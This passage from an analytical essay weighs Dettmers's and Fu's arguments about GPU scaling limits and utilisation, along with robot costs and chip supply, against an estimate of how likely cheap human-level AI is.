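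His main reason is that chips are limited by how fast they can move data. With smaller transistors, designers could easily fit far more arithmetic circuits on a chip, but they couldn't supply those circuits with data, because memory has to sit some distance away, and a larger memory is further away and slower. He also thinks that steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs supplied that growth for a while. Without further improvements, developers would have to spend exponentially more, and he predicted that this would become physically infeasible after one or two more years.

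Dettmers's date of 2018 is hard to reconcile with prices. By Epoch AI's measure, which excludes most of the gain from shorter number formats, the GB300 of 2025 gives 2.3 times as much computation per dollar as the H100 of 2022. A one-time feature also lowers a buyer's costs as much as any other improvement. Dettmers is more convincing about the future, because number formats can't keep shrinking and memory already limits many jobs.

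*Together AI's Research POV (2025)* summarises the reply by Dan Fu, who leads the company's work on low-level GPU software. Fu argued that developers were wasting most of their hardware's capacity. Leading training runs, such as the one for DeepSeek-V3, often used only about 20% of the chips' peak rate, and running models often used less than 10%. He added that the models of 2025 had trained on older chips, so they did not yet show the effect of the newest clusters. Together AI sells computing services, so it benefits if people believe that better software can get more out of a GPU.

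Fu's figure is half the 40% assumed in the worked example for the H100, so at 20% utilisation a dollar would buy only 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Raising utilisation from 20% to 100% would give a fivefold gain, equal to four years of hardware progress at 49% a year, but this gain too could happen only once. Utilisation is lower when running models, so it could rise by a larger factor, but much of the waste comes from waiting for memory, as Dettmers describes, and batching reduces that waste only when there are enough users.

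Dettmers and Fu continued the argument on a podcast in January 2026. Their positions are compatible, although *The End of GPU Scaling?* (Turck, 2026) presents them as a choice between physical limits and unused performance. If Dettmers is right about chips and Fu is right about software, costs will keep falling for several years and then fall more slowly.

Neither man's hardware argument settles how capable AI will become. Dettmers suspected that progress was reaching a plateau, but in July 2026 Wiblin reported no sign of one in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The index had risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it had before. The rising cost of running the best models does fit Dettmers's claim that each further gain takes more resources.

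### Physical work and the rest of the economy

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a standard that applies to nearly all work, but the evidence from 2026 covers little of that work. Software is unusually well suited to AI because a computer can check many of the results, which makes training easier. Wiblin warns that AI's progress on longer and messier tasks could lag by years, even inside AI companies.

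Physical work needs a robot as well as a model. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggested allowing $10 of the $25 an hour for the robot, so one that lasted 20,000 hours could cost up to $200,000. In 2023 Boston Dynamics sold its four-legged Spot for $75,000, and Tesla said that its humanoid Optimus might eventually sell for $20,000, so robots were not obviously too expensive. Making enough of them was a bigger problem. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that 800 billion hours of physical work a year, about 8% of the world's total, would take 40 million new robots annually.

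Dettmers is more pessimistic because robots need training data from the physical world, which is expensive to collect. He also thinks that many of the remaining jobs, such as folding laundry at home, aren't worth automating. About 90% of workers earn less than $25 an hour, so a robot that costs $25 an hour would be too expensive for most current jobs.

Even for office work, a low cost of production doesn't guarantee a low price. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that doing a tenth of the world's work would take about 250 million AI workers running half the time. If each needed only as much computation as the 405-billion-weight model above, one H100 could run about twelve, and the job would take about 20 million H100s. That many is feasible, since JPMorgan expects chipmakers to ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, most of them faster than an H100. But if one chip could replace several people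 earning $25 an hour, companies would bid its rent far above $2.95 an hour until supply caught up.

The low cost of current AI is not enough on its own to reject the 0.4% estimate. If human-level AI were certain to cost under $25 an hour and the other nine estimates stayed the same, the total would rise to 2.5%. Those nine include a 40% chance that AI learns new jobs faster than people do, a 60% chance of cheap and capable robots, and a 46% chance of enough chips and power. The 46% should rise too, because it depends partly on how much computation each AI would need.
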